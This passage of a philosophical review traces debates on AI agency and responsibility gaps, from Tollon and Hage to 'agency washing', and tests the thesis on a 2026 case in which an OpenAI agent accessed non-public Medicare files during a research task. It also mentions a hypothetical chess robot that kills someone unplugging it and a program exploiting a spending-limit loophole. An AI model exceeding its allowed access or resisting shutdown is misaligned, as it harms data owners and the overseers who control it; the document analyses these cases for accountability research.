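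Johnson and Noorman base all of this on the principle that people are and always should be responsible for the behaviour of machines, including machines that learn. They accept that people may one day come to believe that nobody is responsible for certain machines. But they say this would happen because people had decided to trust learning algorithms and stop holding one another responsible, not because the technology made it unavoidable.

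This directly challenges Matthias, who presented the responsibility gap as a consequence of how learning machines work. The challenge succeeds to the extent that responsibility depends on assigning duties, but practices can't meet every condition for blame. An air force can give an operator the duty to stop a drone's mistaken attack, but an operator who has two seconds to understand what the software is doing can't realistically carry out that duty. The designers would have to slow the attack, or the air force would have to place the duty on whoever approved such a fast system.

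### Tollon's objections to the third kind of agency

In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, the philosopher Fabio Tollon accepts that causal efficacy and acting for someone are kinds of agency machines can have, but he has two objections to how Johnson and Noorman use "autonomy".

Tollon first objects that even the engineering sense of "autonomous" misdescribes how people develop these systems. The objection draws on work by Richard Alterman, who in 2000 questioned the division between a stage in which people prepare a system and a stage in which it runs by itself. When a running system encounters an error, people take it back, repair it and restart it, so its intelligence is a joint product of people and machine. Tollon infers that "autonomous" does not apply to the design of AI systems, and that Johnson therefore need not worry that anyone will confuse machine autonomy with human autonomy.

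The observation about development seems right, and Johnson and Noorman would welcome it, since they make much the same point about the people behind the automatic pilot. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a system that people built and often repair can still run for some time without direct control, as a clock does between windings. Even if the word applied to nothing, it could still mislead people. The defence reports used it in several senses, and Johnson and Noorman were worried about confusion over those senses.

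Tollon's second objection is that the moral sense of autonomy brings in the unsettled debate about free will. In 2006 Johnson had treated human freedom as something mysterious that machines lack. Tollon takes this to presuppose libertarianism, the view that people have free will and could not have it if earlier causes determined everything they did. Many philosophers reject that view. If moral agency depends on this kind of free will, people would have to settle the long-running debate before they could say anything about machines. Tollon prefers less demanding accounts, in which autonomy might be the ability to govern oneself or to act according to one's aims.

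This objection is stronger. Johnson and Noorman try to stay out of the dispute by noting that philosophers still disagree about whether and how people are free. But they take a side when they write that people's intentional behaviour is "outside the ordinary realm of material causality". They did not need to, because the difference between the traffic light and the police officer depends on whether someone can understand a task, use judgement and explain what they did. People can plainly do these things whether or not earlier causes determine their choices.

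Tollon also accuses Johnson of conflating autonomy with moral responsibility, and gives the example of a drone that flies by itself to a location programmed by a person. Its strike kills civilians because the person chose the wrong place. The drone was autonomous after take-off, but nobody would hold it responsible. The example is fair but odd to use against Johnson and Noorman, who themselves say that operating independently is not enough for moral status.

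However, giving up the claim about causality would weaken Johnson and Noorman's case for calling the suggestion that machines might have moral autonomy "misconceived". Their position is easy to defend if autonomy requires an escape from ordinary causes. If it requires only understanding, judgement and the ability to answer for oneself, then whether a machine could have it depends partly on what engineers manage to build.

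## The argument in the age of machine learning and AI agents, 2015–2026

The thesis's central claim, that talk of machines as agents can hide human responsibility, became more pressing as programs began to learn from huge amounts of data and carry out long tasks on their own. Much of the later work relevant to the claim doesn't cite Noorman. Some writers reached similar conclusions from the same STS literature, while others argued that people could hold the machines themselves responsible.

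### Sociotechnical blindness

Deborah Johnson continued the argument with a new co-author, Mario Verdicchio. *Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017) does not cite Noorman but makes much the same complaint about how researchers present AI to the public. Researchers use "autonomy" as a metaphor for several kinds of computation, and the public takes it to mean that a machine has free will and interests of its own. Researchers also overlook the people involved in an AI system and the decisions those people made in creating it, which Johnson and Verdicchio call "sociotechnical blindness".

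As a remedy, they propose a change of vocabulary. A "computational artefact" is a program, together with any sensors and moving parts. An "AI system" is the artefact plus the people who run and use it, their institutions, and the meaning it has for them. For example, a drone that selects its own targets is an artefact, while the AI system also includes the officers who decide when to launch it and the governments that treat its strike as an act of war.

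Johnson and Verdicchio define an artefact's autonomy without mentioning free will. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers needs no help while it runs, but it isn't autonomous, because the programmer fixed every step in advance. A program that buys shares in the best company is more autonomous, because its purchases depend on market data that arrive during the run. If two companies tie, the program could ask its user to choose, but it would be more autonomous if it used a random number instead. The purchase would then be unpredictable only because nobody would know the number beforehand.

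Johnson and Verdicchio stress that such unpredictability has limits. Owners can't predict the path of a robot vacuum cleaner, but they know it won't climb the walls. A Microsoft chatbot learned racial slurs from Twitter users, but it did not learn to use internet banking. Steve Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot that kills a person who tries to unplug it. Johnson and Verdicchio respond that somebody would first have had to give the robot the sensors, limbs and software to do so.

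This part of the argument has aged badly. An agent with a web browser can do much of what a person can do at a computer, including internet banking, and its designers do not write a separate instruction for each action. Giving it the browser is still a human decision, which is the main point Johnson and Verdicchio need to establish. But knowing who made that decision does little to help predict what the agent will do next, so they were too quick to call the public's fears misdirected. They worried that such fears might impede AI research, and it seems that emphasizing the human role in AI can also reassure the public.

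Their reply to Matthias has a similar weakness. He imagined a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping and then runs into a child. Johnson and Verdicchio answer that the designers should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. This is convincing for the dog, since anyone can foresee that a galloping robot might hit something, but less convincing for a purchasing program that finds a loophole nobody had noticed in its spending limit.

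### An argument for holding machines responsible

The most direct challenge to Noorman's position came from Maastricht itself, where the legal philosopher Jaap Hage argued in 2017 that people could hold autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars and trading programs, responsible for what they do. He relied on the kind of analogy between humans and machines that the thesis criticises, but he argued that humans are more like machines than we assume, rather than making the more usual claim that machines are more like humans.

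Hage first denies that intention and free will make a relevant difference between people and machines. Hage argues that, as far as science can tell, only physical events cause bodily movements. A brain state may correspond to an intention, but the experience of intending does not itself move a muscle. Human actions are therefore part of the same physical chain of events as those of machines.

He infers that people attribute agency to one another rather than discover it in the world. They already attribute acts that involve no bodily movement, such as a father's deliberate failure to feed his baby, and they attribute acts to organisations. They can do the same with a program, and this may help them predict its behaviour.

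Hage rejects the obvious reply that people can deserve blame because they could have acted differently. Hage argues that the capacity to act differently is also something we attribute, so it can't justify the practice of blaming people. Suppose a driver crashes because his children are quarrelling in the back seat. Given all the facts, including the quarrel, the crash either had to happen or was a matter of chance, and Hage thinks the driver deserves no blame in either case. If we leave out the quarrel and consider only that he is a competent driver, he could have avoided the crash, but we have chosen which facts to leave out.

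Hage therefore turns to consequences, arguing that we should hold people liable if this improves their behaviour or other people's, or satisfies those who want somebody to answer for a harm. The same test applies to machines. Liability would have no effect on a simple program that doesn't take it into account. But a programmer might make a program more careful if people were going to hold it liable, and a sophisticated program might adjust its own behaviour. Hage concedes that holding the programmers or users liable may work better.

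Noorman could accept much of this, since the dissertation also treats autonomy as a notion that people use to organise the world, and levelling as a choice. Hage makes the choice openly and asks what is wrong with it. But it doesn't follow from our choosing which facts to leave out that capacity can't justify blame, because some of these choices are better than others. We can find out whether the driver usually manages to ignore his children, and whether a warning would have made him pull over. These facts distinguish him from a driver who had a stroke, even if physics explains both crashes.

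Noorman could also object to the consequences of Hage's position. If a court made the hospital's purchasing program liable for the €180,000 of gloves, the program would have no money to pay. Somebody would have to fund its debts, decide how much it should hold in reserve, and judge whether it could go on ordering. Hage shows that a society could hold machines responsible without making a metaphysical mistake, but people would still have to answer for those arrangements. If holding programs liable one day made them behave better, Noorman would need to explain why that was not a good enough reason to do it.

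### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, who do not cite Noorman either, compare autonomous machines with organisations such as companies and universities. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it. They argue that no such case can exist. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So whenever blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, which contradicts the condition that no human can be blamed.

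The argument works only against that definition, and Matthias does not have to claim that blame is fitting. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks acknowledge in a footnote that there are other useful conceptions of the gap. They also accept that some harms are accidents for which nobody is to blame, so the cases that worried Matthias remain, but are called accidents instead of gaps.

Their account of why people believe in responsibility gaps is more useful to Noorman. One reason is that people overlook the "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, who may be indirectly to blame when a machine with no operator causes harm. Another is the "anthropomorphic mistake". Robert Sparrow, for example, observed that a human who did what an autonomous weapon might do would immediately face a war crimes charge. This makes it seem that an equal amount of blame is missing when the weapon does it.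 But if the weapon is no more a moral agent than a young child is, there was no such blame to begin with. Noorman worries that comparing machines with people stops us from looking for those responsible, whereas in Sparrow's example the comparison leads us to look for a culprit who may not exist.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose talking about control gaps instead. An agent has a control gap if its control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate, and it therefore exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has such a gap, but a careful driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes does not. The acceptable risk may be lower for machines than for people, since we might forgive human weaknesses that engineers could remove from a machine.

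The enablers have a duty to close these gaps, even if no accident ever happens. They can make the machine respond better to moral considerations, give operators the means to intervene, add safety barriers, or restrict where the machine operates, for instance by keeping drones away from built-up areas. These measures give Noorman's question about the conditions of use some practical content.

The proposal also weakens the thesis's claim in one respect, since calling machines agents evidently doesn't hide the people behind them from a writer who is looking for those people. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks readily call machines agents, and even consider turning them into full moral agents to close a control gap, yet they pay close attention to the people behind the machines.

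They also argue that companies can't escape blame by arranging for a machine to do wrong, because the companies would be indirectly to blame for the arrangement. They are right about who deserves blame, but Noorman's claim is about whether people ask how the machine came to be in use. If nobody asks, a company that deserves blame may still avoid it.

### The incentive to blame the model

In *Agents without Agency*, a paper for the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, Timaite and Castelle argue that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that AI models are agents. If a model then fails badly, the blame may fall on an opaque neural network instead of on the company that sells it. They warn that giving AI agents legal personhood would allow "agency washing", in which companies avoid liability for what their products do.

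The evidence for this is conceptual. Timaite and Castelle searched for well-cited works on AI agents, followed the citations in both directions, and closely read a small number of definitions that they considered exemplary. They assess six definitions from the 1990s in detail. All six include the agent's control over its behaviour, but five do not include accountability, such as an obligation to others or openness to praise and blame. The exception is Cristiano Castelfranchi's 1994 definition, which treats autonomy as a social notion. They also criticise a more recent OpenAI white paper for describing "agenticness" as a potentially helpful property of a system.

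This reasonably supports the claim that researchers' definitions tended to leave out accountability. It doesn't show that companies promote the word "agent" to avoid blame, or that they would succeed. Researchers who defined agents in 1995 could hardly have been trying to protect the makers of today's language models. A better test would be to give people two descriptions of the same accident, one about an agent and one about the company that deployed it, and compare whom they blame.

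Some of the works that Timaite and Castelle cite support the opposite view. Experiments by Stuart and Kneer in 2021 suggest that people are more likely to look for a human to hold accountable when a robot causes harm. Another cited work, a legal article, discusses Moffatt v Air Canada, in which the airline was held liable for a chatbot's false statement.

Timaite and Castelle's theory of agency creates a further difficulty. They regard agency as a status that people grant in their dealings with one another, and that brings accountability, rather than as a property inside an individual. They accept that language models "indeed are agents" for those researchers who treat them that way. But then a company that persuaded everyone to treat its model as an agent would have made it one, and could hardly be accused of saying anything false. Noorman's version is less vulnerable to this problem because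 it allows us to ask whether people have good reasons to treat a machine as an agent. Timaite and Castelle do suggest that regulators could take up that question by licensing AI agents, much as California has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars.

They do not cite Noorman, but they cite Bijker and Suchman. The resemblance to the thesis therefore comes partly from shared sources and is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected fields would be.

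### Noorman on who should decide

Noorman's later work has shifted from the question of who is responsible for machines towards the question of who should decide how people use them. The 2023 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites the thesis for the engineering sense of autonomy, along with *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a book by John Zerilli, Noorman and others.

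The revised entry also discusses American judges who used software to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. The judges did not fully understand how it calculated the probabilities, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. They could rely on the software without anyone calling it an agent, and trade secrets can hide the basis of a decision at least as effectively as the metaphor of agency can.

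Another addition is "tracking", a condition that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set for meaningful human control. It requires a system to respond to the reasons that the relevant people have for using it. Suppose developers train a program on pictures of wolves in snow and huskies in towns. It may learn to detect snow, and then mistake a wolf in a town for a husky. A farmer who hears that the program "recognises wolves" will assume that it looks for roughly what a person would look for. The metaphor hides both this fault and the developers' choice of pictures.

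In 2023 Noorman and the philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra took up the politics of such choices in *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective*, which is concerned with AI that makes decisions which bind people whether they like it or not. In one example, software schedules the charging of electric cars in a neighbourhood that produces and shares its own renewable energy. Some machine learning models use the power very efficiently but leave drivers little choice about when to charge, while others are less efficient but offer flexible times through price incentives. The choice of model therefore affects who can use their car in the morning, even though it looks like a technical matter.

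In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes wider public participation in the governance of AI. According to Noorman and Swierstra, he thinks that democratic institutions should settle broad matters, such as standards of performance, and leave details such as the training data to experts and companies, because the details don't justify the resources that democracy requires. Noorman and Swierstra reply that the details can change what a broad decision means in practice. For example, a public body may call for a fair distribution of electricity, and a company that supplies the software may treat this as a problem of finding the best price.

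They judge AI by three tasks of a democratic system, taken from the political theorist Mark Warren: including people, helping them form a collective will, and enabling them to make decisions together. They want people to develop and use AI in ways that support these tasks. They also call AI "an actor in a political system", so Noorman still uses the language of agency. "Actor" presumably refers to causal efficacy here, since they emphasise that the interests of many people shape what the technology does.

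The reply to Himmelreich is persuasive about car charging, but he is still partly right about the burden of participation, since residents can't debate every setting. Participation can also make it harder to say who must answer for a decision. Suppose the residents vote for a charging rule, and a nurse can't get to an emergency shift because the car's battery is empty. The software company can point out that the residents chose the rule, and the residents can say that nobody explained what it would do. Someone still needs to be responsible for dealing with the nurse's complaint.

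Later papers on democratizing AI cite the article by Noorman and Swierstra, whose influence is separate from that of the thesis. Noorman is now an associate professor of responsible AI, and the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences staff profile *Merel Noorman* describes democratization as a central theme of Noorman's work.

### The Medicare breach of 2026

A 2026 breach of an Australian government website can test the thesis's claim, although this application is not Noorman's own. In June, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the breach in September, after the government revealed it. If agent talk hides human responsibility, descriptions of the agent as the culprit should have drawn attention away from OpenAI.

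Such descriptions appeared in the headlines of both Coker's article and Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026), where the agent "hacks". The word suggests an intruder who knows that they should not be there, and readers may wonder what the agent was after. Health Tech World also gives a plainer summary, in which the agent "accessed" the data during a health research task, and this raises the question of who gave it the task. The summary of Robinson's *OpenAI's Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions* (2026) refers to a time when AI agents "gain autonomy", which leaves out the people who give it to them. But the same sentence reports a call for monitoring and accountability from Findlay Whitelaw of the security company Exabeam.

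OpenAI and the Australian government both faced scrutiny. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response, and Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, reported that officials were furious that the company had taken months to disclose the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and text messages to examine delays in Canberra and who knew what and when.

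So the simplest version of the claim fails in this case. Journalists wrote about an agent that hacks, and the prime minister still blamed the company for its slow response. It probably helped that the headlines said "OpenAI agent", which names the owner along with the agent. A headline about a "rogue AI" would have been a harder test because it names no owner.

A narrower version of the claim may still hold. The complaint that OpenAI took "way too long" is about what the company did after the breach. Late disclosure is fairly easy to judge, because it depends on when people at the company told the government, if they did at all. It is harder to establish who approved the research task, what limits they set on the sites the agent could enter, and who was watching it in June. Even if OpenAI had reported the breach the next morning, it would still have owed the Australian government answers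 to those questions.

This is also an easy case for accountability, because the victim was a government whose officials could demand an explanation, and journalists wanted to know what had happened. If an agent got into the files of a small dental practice, the dentist might have only the company's own account. It would then matter much more whether that account began with what the agent did or with what the company had allowed it to do.
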